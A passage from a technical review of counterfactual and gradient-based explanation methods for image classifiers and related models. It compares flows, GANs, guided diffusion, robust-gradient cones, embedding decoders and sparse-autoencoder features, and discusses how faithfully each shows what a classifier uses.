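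The generator took about 15 hours to train and produced each state in less than a millisecond. The searches needed no training but took 35 to 191 seconds per state. They also needed a simulator that could restart from any state, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function themselves.

With such a simulator, an investigator can watch what the agent does next. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Frost and colleagues did something similar in 2021, guiding agents into unfamiliar states and showing people how the agents behaved from there. Where no simulator is available, a learned model of the game might replace it. *Look Back* (2026) uses a diffusion model to draw what would have happened in a dinosaur game if the agent had acted differently, while keeping the randomly placed obstacles where they were. Such a model could show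 what an agent does after a generated state, but it would be least reliable for states unlike those in its training data, and a search for extreme estimates tends to produce such states.

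## Photograph classifiers: how much of the picture comes from the image generator

Investigators can sometimes check a generated game screen by restarting the game from it and watching the agent play. For an altered photograph, the most direct check is to run the classifier on it again. This confirms that the picture as a whole changes the classifier's output, but the generator may have made a dozen changes, and perhaps only one of them affects the output.

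### An invertible generator

The autoencoder in the chest X-ray study lost details that the classifiers used. A normalising flow loses no details because it is exactly invertible, so each image has one code, and decoding that code returns the same image. The drawback is that the code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values.

A flow can therefore produce any image, including one covered in noise, and it lacks the protection that a short embedding gives against adversarial examples. Dombrowski and colleagues, who call their method diffeomorphic counterfactuals (a diffeomorphism is a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse), show that the flow's training provides a different kind of protection. Training raises the probability q that the flow gives to real images:

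log q(x) = log q_Z(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The first term measures how likely the code z is under a standard normal distribution, and the second measures how much the inverse flow stretches the space around the image x. To make both terms high, the flow has to compress the normally distributed codes into the thin region where real images lie.

Suppose real images have a spread of 1 along the sheet and 0.01 across it. Moving the code by one unit then moves the image by 1 along the sheet but 0.01 across it. The factor J Jᵀ squares these strengths, so a latent step keeps the part of the pixel gradient along the sheet and multiplies the part across it by 0.0001. Even if the classifier is 100 times as sensitive across the sheet as along it, the image still moves 100 times as far along the sheet as across it.

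Dombrowski and colleagues' proof that latent steps stay on the manifold assumes that the data lie very close to the manifold and that the flow is well trained. Nobody can check either condition directly for photographs. The Jacobians of their trained flows had a few large singular values and many small ones, which fits the first condition. But the second can fail. In Pegios and colleagues' data, latent steps crossed a hole that the flow had represented poorly.

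The same calculation also shows a drawback of latent gradient steps. If the flow is linear, J Jᵀ is exactly the covariance matrix of the images, and a latent gradient step is the covariance-corrected step from the two-number example. It therefore enlarges a dog's ears along with its muzzle, even if the classifier scores only muzzle length. A real flow's Jacobian varies from image to image, so this holds only roughly, but a step that keeps a photograph realistic will tend to also change whatever usually accompanies the feature being scored.

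In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) trained a network to shift a face's latent code in an image generator so that one attribute changes, and found that other attributes changed too. They count this in the method's favour because the faces stay typical of real ones. But they also use the faces to estimate how often changing an attribute such as baldness would change whether a classifier labels a face attractive. If the generator ages every face it makes balder, the estimate for baldness includes the effect of age.

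### Tests on digits, faces, X-rays and crowds

Dombrowski and colleagues tried their method on four collections of images. They altered handwritten fours until a classifier was 99% confident that they were nines, and did the same for faces without blond hair and for healthy chest X-rays. The fours kept their slant and stroke width while the gap at the top closed. The faces changed mostly in the hair, and the X-rays brightened in the centre, which made the heart look larger.

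The fourth network counted pedestrians in a shopping mall. When the search raised the count, people appeared at the edge of the picture or around areas that were already dark. The network may count dark patches as people, or a dark patch may be the easiest place for the flow to draw a person.

To check that the changes were more than adversarial noise, Dombrowski and colleagues ran a second, much simpler classifier on the altered images. It assigned images from the latent search to the target class far more often than it did images from a pixel search. Adding a penalty on distance, as an earlier method had done, kept the images closer to the originals, but the second classifier then assigned them to the target class less often.

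This check shows that the altered face looks blond, but not that the first classifier relies on hair. If that classifier recognised blond people by a studio's watermark, an accurate picture of what it had learned would show the watermark, and the second classifier would probably not label that picture blond. Agreement between classifiers is good evidence against adversarial noise, but it also favours pictures of features that most classifiers would use.

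Flows need too much memory for very large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues also used GANs, which lose detail. One GAN failed to redraw a raised arm properly and changed backgrounds more than the flow did. Another produced faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which the researchers shrank to 64 by 64 before running the classifier. The classifier received one pixel for every 256 in the picture, so the sharp strands of hair had to come from the generator.

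### Steering a diffusion model

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted pictures for classifiers of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used a diffusion model that had learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels:

1. Add noise to the original photograph, stopping halfway through a 200-step process so that its rough layout survives.
2. At each step back, estimate the clean image and run the classifier on it, because an ordinary classifier works badly on noisy images.
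3. Compute the gradient of the log probability of the target class, and the gradient of the distance from the original photograph.
4. Scale both gradients to length one, then shift the diffusion model's next image along the first (with a weight of 0.1) and against the second (with a weight of 0.15).

Without the scaling, they could find no settings that worked across different photographs and classifiers.

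Augustin and colleagues argue that anything specific to the target class must come from the classifier, because the diffusion model was trained without labels. This is only partly true, because the diffusion model has still learned which things appear together. Once the classifier's gradient starts to turn a patch into a bee, the diffusion model may add a flower.

The method hardly worked with an ordinary classifier. Augustin and colleagues edited a picture of a ladybird until Swin, an accurate modern classifier, gave "weevil" a probability of 0.99, but the picture had barely changed. The gradient of such a classifier contains many small, patternless components, and the diffusion model does not remove all of them.

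*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the same problem, but only when adding disease. An ordinary classifier's gradient added barely noticeable signs of diabetic eye disease to healthy retinas, although it was enough to remove such signs from diseased ones. Cohen and colleagues also found that removing disease gave clearer pictures than adding it. A diffusion model probably makes removal easier still, since it can fill a damaged area with ordinary tissue after only a slight push from the gradient.

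### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

An adversarially robust classifier is trained on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image no longer alter its classification. A search has to make larger changes to raise the classifier's output, and these changes are usually recognizable. Robust classifiers tend to be less accurate. The one Augustin and colleagues used classifies 57.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with more than 87% for Swin, so explaining it would reveal little about Swin.

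Augustin and colleagues combine the two gradients. Around the inspected classifier's gradient they draw a cone that contains every direction within 30° of it. If the robust classifier's gradient lies inside the cone, the search follows it unchanged. Otherwise the search follows the nearest direction on the cone's edge:

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · p ≈ 0.87v + 0.5p

Here v is the inspected classifier's gradient and p is the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to v, both scaled to length one. A small step along u still raises the inspected classifier's output, at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

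With this change, the pictures show convincing weevils and butterflies, but what makes them convincing may come from the robust classifier. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, having found that the robust classifier confounds the method's pictures. Whenever the two gradients are more than 30° apart, the search follows the edge of the cone, where the share of p is the largest the method allows. On its own, v causes almost no visible change, so most of the visible change in those cases probably comes from p.

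Augustin and colleagues answer that they chose a cone no wider than 30° to keep the search close to the inspected classifier's gradient. But they also found that cones of 15° or less often gave pictures without features of the target class. This supports the objection, because it means the features often appear only when the robust gradient contributes enough. They also reply that replacing the robust classifier with either of two others changed the pictures no more than a new random seed did. This is weak evidence, because they compared the pictures by eye for two starting photographs, and three robust classifiers trained in similar ways may share the same features.

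An appendix on spurious features supports them better. When they searched for "Granny Smith" using the robust classifier alone, the pictures contained written text as well as apples. The pictures for Swin and another ordinary classifier, ConvNeXt, had no text. At least in this case, using the cone did not transfer the robust classifier's text to the other classifiers' pictures.

### A picture for a network that has learned nothing

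Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the objection by including a network with random weights. Its gradients contain no information about cheetahs or leopards, so it should not lead to convincing pictures of either. They altered 50 photographs for each of six pairs of similar classes, with and without the cone, and ran other classifiers on the altered images. The table shows how one of these classifiers, a separate network trained on noisy images, classified them.

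| Inspected network | Inspected network gives the target class, with cone | Same, without cone | Judge gives the target class, with cone | Same, without cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 40% | 5% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 45% | 6% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 43% | 6% |
| The robust classifier itself | 84% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Random weights | 0% | 0% | 22% | 1% |

With the cone, 22% of the random network's pictures passed as the target class. That is about half the rate for the three ordinary classifiers, although the rates varied widely between pairs of classes. Without the cone, the random network's rate fell to 1%, so the leopards came from the robust classifier. The ordinary classifiers' higher rates suggest that they also contribute to the pictures.

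Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any picture that does not change the inspected network's answer. This would remove all of the random network's pictures. It would remove few of Swin's, because every small step along the cone raises Swin's output, whichever network supplied the visible features.

They also interpret the failures differently from Augustin and colleagues. They argue that if an altered picture changes one classifier's answer but no other's, users have learned that this classifier relies on features with little connection to the class, and should trust it less. That conclusion is reasonable for images like the altered ones, but, as with any adversarial example, the failure doesn't show which features the classifier uses on ordinary photographs.

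Farid and colleagues do without the robust classifier. Their diffusion model can predict noise with or without the target class as input, and the difference between the two predictions gives a direction that would make the image look more like that class. They divide the latent code into patches and, in each patch, compare this direction with the gradient of the classifier being inspected. If the angle between the two is too large, they set the classifier's gradient to zero in that patch.

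Every class-specific push now comes from the inspected classifier, which answers the objection to the cone. But the filter keeps only the pushes that match what the diffusion model has learned about the class. If a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's copyright notice, the diffusion model might not associate the notice with horses, and the filter would then remove the gradient the investigator needed.

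### Realism and faithfulness

An image prior is anything in the method that favours realistic pictures, such as a generator, a robust gradient or a filter. If the prior is too weak, the method produces adversarial changes. When Farid and colleagues followed a classifier's gradient directly in their autoencoder's latent space, without the diffusion model, the classifier's answer changed but people could see no difference in the picture.

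If the prior is too strong, it can hide an odd feature that the classifier uses. A clean example of this is harder to find, because the hidden feature doesn't appear in the picture. The closest example is the GAN that could not redraw a raised arm. If the classifier had relied on the arm, no search through that GAN could have shown it properly.

An odd feature does appear in the pictures if it was common in the generator's training data. Augustin and colleagues found human faces and hands in pictures for "tench", a fish that anglers hold up in many of ImageNet's photographs. Pictures for "bee" showed flowers, sometimes without a bee, and those for "white shark" showed the bars of diving cages. The generator was also trained on ImageNet, so it could draw all of these, but it could also have added some of them with little influence from the classifier. We can't rule that out from the pictures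 alone.

Repeating the search with a different generator could show where the hands come from. The update that Goldwasser and Hooker use works with any generator that has a compact latent space, including ones trained on other image collections. If a generator trained on few pictures of anglers still produced hands around the fish, the hands would be much more likely to come from the classifier.

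### Features planted in the data

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that the field has paid too much attention to realism and small changes. They write that an ugly picture that reveals the right feature is better than a beautiful one that doesn't. They ask instead that the change reflect what the classifier generally responds to and involve few features, and that the method produce several different pictures when the classifier uses several features.

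Even when a generator keeps the images realistic, the search can follow small, accidental bumps in the classifier's output. Bender and colleagues train a second network to copy the classifier's outputs, and they use altered and blended training images to smooth out the bumps. The search follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model and stops when the original classifier's answer changes. It then blocks the changes made in the first picture to produce a second one.

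Like the robust classifier, the copy is an extra network that could introduce its own features. But it is safer than the robust classifier because it learns from the inspected classifier's outputs, so it should pick up shortcuts such as relying on a watermark. The smoothing could still remove a narrow feature that the original uses.

Bender and colleagues tested the method on classifiers whose shortcuts they had planted:

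- In photographs of faces, a mark like a copyright tag in the bottom right corner went with smiling.
- In artificial images of a square, the brightness of the background went with the brightness of the square, which was the feature that mattered. The classifier learned to use the background, which covers more pixels.
- In microscope images of tissue, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

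The researchers compared their method with three others, all using the same type of diffusion model. For each method, a simulated user who knew the truth looked at the pictures and proposed corrections to the training data, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. The table gives the percentage of the classifier's errors that retraining removed, measured on images without the planted link. A negative number means the classifier got worse.

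| Method | Tag, convolutional network | Tag, vision transformer | Square | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues' method | 69.6 | 30.9 | 93.4 | 22.0 |
| ACE | 37.8 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| FastDiME | 8.3 | 0.2 | −3.3 | 16.3 |
| DiME | 3.0 | −0.4 | 9.3 | −3.8 |

The new method was best in every column, though only by a small margin on the tissue images. On the squares, it changed the classifier's answer for every image, and it changed the background about as often as the classifier relied on the background. ACE changed the answer for only 3.4% of the images. DiME changed it for 31.9%, but never by changing the background.

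Bender and colleagues also made a fresh copy of each classifier and checked whether the altered images changed its answer too. For the tag on the convolutional network, 100% of their own images did, compared with 55.9% for ACE and 12.4% for DiME. This score needs more caution because their search already follows the gradient of such a copy, which gives it an advantage. The errors removed by retraining are a fairer measure, although a real user would not know the truth in advance.

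They also removed one component at a time in tests on the squares data set. Without the diffusion model, the share of altered images that passed the test with the fresh copy fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, and retraining removed 32.8% of the errors instead of 93.4%. Without the smoothing, the search almost never changed the classifier's answer. On this data set, the diffusion model made the pictures more faithful as well as more realistic.

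A generator can easily draw backgrounds of different brightness, so that result does not remove the dilemma. A harder test would plant a mark in the classifier's training images but not in the generator's. It would also suit newer methods such as *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026), which use flow matching, a way of training generators that is closely related to diffusion.

Blocking earlier changes can also reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. Bender and colleagues' method produced two pictures that made a classifier stop labelling a face as blond, one with darker hair and one with a more masculine face. An investigator who saw only the first would have concluded that the classifier had simply learned hair colour.

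## Decoding the inspected network's own embedding

In most of the photograph studies, an image generator influenced the direction of the search. Moving the inspected network's own embedding removes that influence, but the decoded picture may not have the embedding the investigator asked for.

### The last layer gives a straight line

Most classifiers compute the score for class c from the embedding r just before their last layer:

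s_c(r) = w_c · r + b_c

Here w_c · r is a weighted sum of the numbers in r, and b_c is a constant. The gradient is therefore the weight vector w_c for every image, and the embedding moves along a straight line:

s_c(r + λw_c) = s_c(r) + λ‖w_c‖²

The slope is constant along this line, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The score also has no maximum, so the calculation does not determine when to stop.

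Suppose the embedding is (1, 0.5) and the weights are (2, −1), which gives a score of 1.5. A λ of 0.5 moves the embedding to (2, 0) and raises the score to 4. A λ of 10 moves it to (21, −9.5) and raises the score to 51.5. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the numbers at this layer are averages of values that cannot be negative. In such a network, no image could produce the embedding at λ = 10, or at any other λ above 0.5, because its second number is negative.

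Clipping each number to the range found in photographs doesn't solve the problem, because all the numbers could still reach their limits at once, as with Nguyen and colleagues' codes.

A change of class provides a stopping point. To move from class a to class b, the investigator follows w_b − w_a, the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The scores become equal at step size λ = (s_a − s_b)/‖w_b − w_a‖², so finding the stopping point requires no search.

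Following the gradient of the log probability instead of the score makes the path curve. This gradient is w_c minus the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, so its direction changes as those probabilities change. The log probability still has no lower peaks to get stuck on, because it is concave (it never bends upwards).

### Further back in the network

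For a 224 by 224 image, each of the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's last embedding is an average over a 7 by 7 grid of positions. Just before the averaging, the network has 100,352 numbers, and the gradient at each position is w_c/49. A step along the gradient therefore adds the same vector at every position. In a photo of a dog, for example, it adds the same vector to the dog and to the sky behind it.

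The remaining layers, further back, contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Which units are active depends on the image, so the gradient now varies across images and positions. It changes abruptly whenever a step switches a unit on or off, and the search can again stall at a local optimum.

An embedding from an earlier layer is a grid of features that keeps more of the image's layout, so the decoder has less missing detail to fill in. *FeatInv* (2025) trains a diffusion model to turn such grids back into images. But this embedding is also longer, which gives the search more ways to raise the score without changing anything recognisable. Cohen and colleagues had a similar problem with long embeddings, which produced scattered spots instead of a larger heart.

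### Linking a classifier to StyleGAN-XL

One way to get a decoder is to map the classifier's embeddings to the codes of an existing generator. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) did this for ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can generate images of all ImageNet classes. They generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, ran them through the classifier, and recorded each image's embedding and the code that produced it. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the code from the embedding. This takes little computation, and neither network needs retraining.

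To test the link, they encoded new generated images and decoded them again. The predicted codes were close to the true ones, and the redrawn images looked much like the originals. This test compared codes and images only for unaltered embeddings, so it does not measure whether encoding an image drawn from a shifted embedding gives back that embedding.

A linear link also loses information, because StyleGAN-XL's code has 512 numbers and the embedding has 2,048. At least 1,536 independent directions in the embedding therefore have no effect on the picture. If part of a class's weight vector lies in those directions, moving the embedding along that part will raise the classifier's score without any visible change.

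Wehrheim and colleagues varied each of the 2,048 numbers separately between its lowest and highest observed values, and used a segmentation network to measure how parts such as the ears, legs and eyes changed. A few numbers mainly affected one part, but many changed several parts together. Changing one number that mattered for several dog breeds altered the colour or the length of the snout and sometimes changed the predicted breed, though it had little effect on the predictions for border collies.

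They also moved whole embeddings from one breed towards another. Their objective raises the target breed's score, lowers the original breed's score with a weight of 0.6, and rewards similarity between the old and new StyleGAN codes. The first two terms alone would move the embedding in a straight line along w_target − 0.6w_original, but the similarity term bends the path. The search stopped when the classifier assigned the generated image to the target breed, or after 2,000 steps.

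On the path from a pug to a chihuahua, the ears grew steadily but the predicted probability jumped, and the images on either side of the jump were nearly indistinguishable. Such a jump is normal for a probability computed from scores and does not by itself indicate an adversarial example. With two classes, the probability goes from 10% to 90% when the difference between their scores changes by only 4.4. If that difference rises steadily from −20 to 20, the jump takes up 11% of the path. An investigator who compares only the images next to the boundary will therefore see very little change, even if the classifier uses clearly visible features.

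All of these pictures started from generated images, because the generator cannot yet reproduce the full variety of real photographs.

### Diffusion models that take an embedding as input

Another kind of decoder is a diffusion model that takes the embedding as extra input, like the one Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent built an earlier one, RCDM, in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021).

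An embedding does not determine a single image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so around any image there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which tiny changes leave a 2,048-number embedding the same, to first order. Which of the possible images the decoder produces depends partly on random noise, so the same embedding gives different pictures when the noise changes.

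Bordes and colleagues use this by decoding one embedding many times. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) states that the embedding contains whatever the pictures have in common and not what varies between them. This rule is useful but too simple, because the decoder may add something to every picture that the embedding does not contain, as with the grass around lawn mowers. The decoder can also ignore something in the embedding, which will then vary from picture to picture.

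This method has been used to compare networks trained on labels with self-supervised ones, which learn without labels by giving altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. Pictures decoded from the self-supervised embeddings kept the object's size and the background's colours, even though self-supervised training should make a network ignore changes of size and colour. Pictures decoded from the embeddings of the network trained on labels varied much more in background and style.

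They also decoded the embeddings of adversarial examples. A photograph of a dog, altered in a way people could hardly see, decoded to a lion when the embedding came from the network trained on labels. With embeddings from two self-supervised networks, it still decoded to a dog until the alteration was visible.

unCLIP is the same kind of decoder for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. *un²CLIP* (2025) points out that generating several images from one embedding helps reveal what the embedding leaves out.

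Because the decoder's output depends on random noise, a single pair of pictures is poor evidence of what a gradient perturbation changed. The investigator should decode the original and shifted embeddings with the same noise, then repeat this with several other noise samples. If the dog's muzzle lengthens every time but a collar appears only once, the collar probably came from the decoder.

### Guiding a diffusion model towards an embedding

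RCDM generates a picture without measuring whether it has the requested embedding. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) adds this measurement to every step. Its decoder needs no training. It steers an existing diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, much as Augustin and colleagues steered theirs, but it reduces the squared distance between the embedding of the estimated clean image and the requested one instead of raising a class probability.

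The first few steps determine the picture's layout, so the method repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times and each later step eight times. Making a single picture takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

Shirahama and colleagues took the embeddings of 200 real photographs, half from MS-COCO and half from ImageNet, and generated pictures to match them. The table gives the average squared distance between the generated pictures' embeddings and the requested ones. These distances are not comparable across networks. The CLIP figures for guided diffusion come from a repeat run, which gave results similar to the first.

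| | CLIP, MS-COCO photographs | CLIP, ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion | 0.057 | 0.092 | 8.6 |
| Nearest other photograph in the collection | 1.30 | 1.24 | 70.7 |
| RCDM | Not tested | Not tested | 277.2 |

The guided pictures matched the target embedding far better than RCDM's pictures, which were on average farther from it than a different photograph was. For CLIP, every guided picture was closer to the target than the nearest other photograph.

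But the pictures were often unrealistic. Three graduate students scored them from 1 (no main object recognisable) to 4 (acceptably similar to the photograph). The average for CLIP was about 2.5, though the main objects were at least recognisable in roughly 90% of the ratings. One wolf had impossible anatomy, and nobody could recognise one grey fox even though its embedding was almost exactly right.

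Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings may depend little on anatomy. They may be right, but their method follows the network's gradient thousands of times, which is also how one finds adversarial examples. The distorted fox shows that CLIP gives a strange image nearly the same embedding as a real fox, but not that a fox's shape has no effect on the embedding of an ordinary photograph.

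### Putting the picture back through the network

To check a picture decoded from a shifted embedding, one can run it through the inspected network again and compare the resulting embedding with the shifted one. The distance between the two means little unless it is compared with the length of the shift. If the shift has length 3 and the distance is 10, the picture may not show the shift at all.

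Some of the gap may be an error that the decoder makes with every embedding. It is therefore better to decode and re-encode both the original and the shifted embedding, then compare the difference between the two results with the requested shift. If the shift raises the calculated score by 10 but the second picture scores only 2 higher than the first, the pictures show only a fifth of the intended change.

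Bordes and colleagues used a more lenient test. They re-encoded each picture, ranked 50,000 photographs by their distance from it, and noted the rank of the original. The average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised networks and 5.65 for the network trained on labels. The original can rank first even if the picture is far from it, because the decoder's error may point in a direction in which photographs hardly differ. For ResNet-50, the average squared distance was 277 between a picture and its target, and 71 between the target and the nearest other photograph. If the error is perpendicular to the line between the two photographs, the picture's squared distance to the other one is 277 + 71 = 348, so the picture is still closer to its target.

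A large gap can also be a sign that the shift has gone too far. Shirahama and colleagues used their decoder to generate pictures from the embeddings of captions, which CLIP places in a different part of its space from images. The gap, measured as average squared distance, was 66. Shrinking the caption embeddings to the typical length of image embeddings reduced it to 2.5, but the pictures still looked little like the photographs the captions described. When the researchers made a photograph's own embedding 20% longer or shorter, the decoder still produced reasonable pictures. They conclude that no real images lie near the captions' embeddings.

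The straight path at the last layer has no built-in stopping point, but the gap could provide one. An investigator could decode the embedding at regular intervals and stop when the gap begins to grow quickly. But a large gap does not prove that no image has the requested embedding, because the decoder may be bad at drawing some real images.

A small gap doesn't guarantee a useful picture either. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, adjusted the pixels of AI-generated paintings to move their embeddings along the direction in which a mixed collection of human and AI paintings varied most. No pixel value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people could barely see a difference. The four paintings reported started between −0.45 and 0.03 along this direction, and one moved from 0.03 to 0.43. Each altered painting would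 pass a re-encoding check because its embedding had moved, but a viewer would learn almost nothing from it.

The risk of matching an embedding with noise is greatest when a search uses the inspected network's gradient to adjust the pixels. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adjusting an image until it matches a caption's embedding mostly produces noise for ordinary CLIP models, but recognisable features for adversarially robust ones. A close match is therefore more convincing from a decoder such as RCDM, which doesn't use that gradient, than from guided diffusion, which does.

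### Directions found without the output

A gradient step usually changes many features at once, because a class score depends on many. Researchers can instead look for directions that each stand for one thing, using only the embeddings of a large image collection. A sparse autoencoder approximates an embedding as a constant plus a sum of feature directions d_k, each multiplied by an activity a_k that is usually zero. At the last layer, this splits the class score into parts:

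s_c = constant + Σ_k a_k (w_c · d_k) + w_c · e

where e is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The product w_c · d_k is how much the score rises when feature k becomes one unit more active. Multiplying it by the feature's standard deviation across ordinary photographs gives a rough measure of how much the feature contributes to ordinary differences in the score. A tint with a steep slope but little variation would rank low, as it should. Strongly correlated features still make the ranking hard to interpret.

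To show one feature, an investigator adds a multiple of d_k to the original embedding and decodes the result. This leaves e unchanged, so the autoencoder's errors don't affect the comparison.

A feature with a clear meaning may still have little effect when changed. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored 65,536 features of a CLIP model on interpretability and steerability. They measured interpretability by how well a feature's activity across images matched a named concept. To measure steerability, they set the feature to a fixed value while CLIP processed a plain white image, then checked whether a language model connected to CLIP described the image with that concept. Only 18.8% of the features scored above average on both.

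That figure depends on using the average as the cut-off, but the study's four groups also show that the two scores are only weakly related. About 49% of the features with above-average interpretability were also above average in steerability, compared with 41% of the rest. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a feature's meaning and its effect as separate questions for image-generating models. It finds a feature by matching a text description to the image patches that activate it most, then tests the feature's direction at several strengths.

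The list of features is also incomplete. Kulkarni and colleagues' autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two ImageNet-related lists. If a classifier relied on one of the missing concepts, nobody could find it by going through the features, although the gradient would still include it, mixed with everything else.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, combine the two approaches. They find directions v_k in CLIP's embeddings, either from labels or as the directions in which the embeddings vary most. They then approximate the classifier with a weighted sum w · z and move the embedding along one direction until that sum changes sign:

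z′ = z − 2 (w · z)/(w · v_k) v_k

The formula takes a single step and gives a separate picture for each direction, but the step is longer for directions the classifier uses less. With a score of 3, a direction with w · v_k = 2 needs a step of 3 units, and one with w · v_k = 0.1 needs a step of 60. The picture that changes most may therefore show the feature that matters least, so comparing the pictures requires knowing the length of each step.

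Bender and Morik tested the method on classifiers of blond hair whose training images linked hair colour to gender. They measured the share of altered images that changed the predictions of both the classifier and a freshly trained copy. For a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, the share was 49%, compared with 10.5% to 11.5% for three older gradient methods. For a ResNet trained from scratch, it was 42%, compared with 92% for the smoothed gradient search that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues had developed earlier. The new method produced pictures about 600 times as fast as that search. Fixed directions seem to work best when the classifier uses the embedding they came from.

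### Real photographs at the extremes

Some autoencoders are trained in a way that encourages each number in the embedding to represent a separate property, so each number provides a candidate direction. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, used such autoencoders, with embeddings of 10 or 32 numbers, to look for shortcuts in data sets. They ranked the numbers by how well each separated the classes, then varied the top few between their lowest and highest observed values and decoded the results.

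In a collection of lemon photographs, one number controlled the zoom. Close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones, a shortcut that nobody seems to have reported before. In chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the number that best separated the classes controlled the patient's position, although the appearance of the lungs changed with it. A classifier could learn either shortcut, but the pictures cannot show whether a particular classifier has, because they were made without any classifier's gradient.

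To confirm what a number represents, Müller and colleagues also look at the real images for which it is lowest and highest. This is easy to do for any direction, and the decoder cannot have invented anything in a real photograph. But any two photographs differ in many ways, so it helps to look at decoded pictures too. If the decoded lemon gets closer and the real photographs at that extreme are also close-ups, zoom is a good explanation.

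The real images also show how far a shift can go before it becomes extreme. For the gradient at the last layer, finding the photographs at the extremes requires no extra work, because sorting photographs by their position along w_c is the same as sorting them by their score for the class.

Photographs at the extremes may still fit several explanations. *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, an illustrated article about the self-supervised network DINOv3, describes two sparse features that produced pictures of strawberries, one of a single berry and the other of many. The pictures suggested that the features distinguished one strawberry from several. The author tested this by changing one property of an input image at a time. Shrinking a single strawberry or adding more strawberries weakened the first feature and strengthened the second. Slicing a large strawberry cut the first feature's activity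 from 0.51 to 0.07. The first feature therefore responds to a single, large, whole strawberry, which the generated pictures alone could not have established.

### Gradients in models of single cells

Bjerregaard, Prada-Luengo and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Single-Cell Models Already Know About Perturbations?*, followed gradients in models that turn a short embedding into the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. Here the decoder is itself the network being inspected, and the output is the predicted activity of a chosen gene. Moving the embedding against that gene's gradient simulates switching the gene off, which biologists can sometimes do in real cells.

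One test of the method used brain immune cells from normal mice and from mice in which researchers had disabled the gene *Irf8*. Lowering the predicted activity of *Irf8* and six genes that seem to vary with it moved the embeddings of normal cells towards those of cells from the altered mice. In another data set, the gradient of predicted toxin injury pointed from untreated muscle cells to treated ones.

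Agreement with a real experiment is stronger evidence than most of the image studies had, but these tests were fairly easy. The models had trained on cells from both groups, and a path that lowers *Irf8* will tend to lead towards the cells that lack it. In the toxin test, the model had also trained on some of the injury labels. A harder test would leave the altered cells out of training and then measure how close the simulated path comes to them.

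Bjerregaard and colleagues came closer to that with a published model of 5.7 million mouse cells, trained without diabetes labels. In insulin-producing pancreatic cells, raising the predicted activity of an insulin gene moved the embeddings of diabetic cells towards those of healthy ones. This agrees with known biology, but the comparison is between sick and healthy animals, and nobody had changed the gene.
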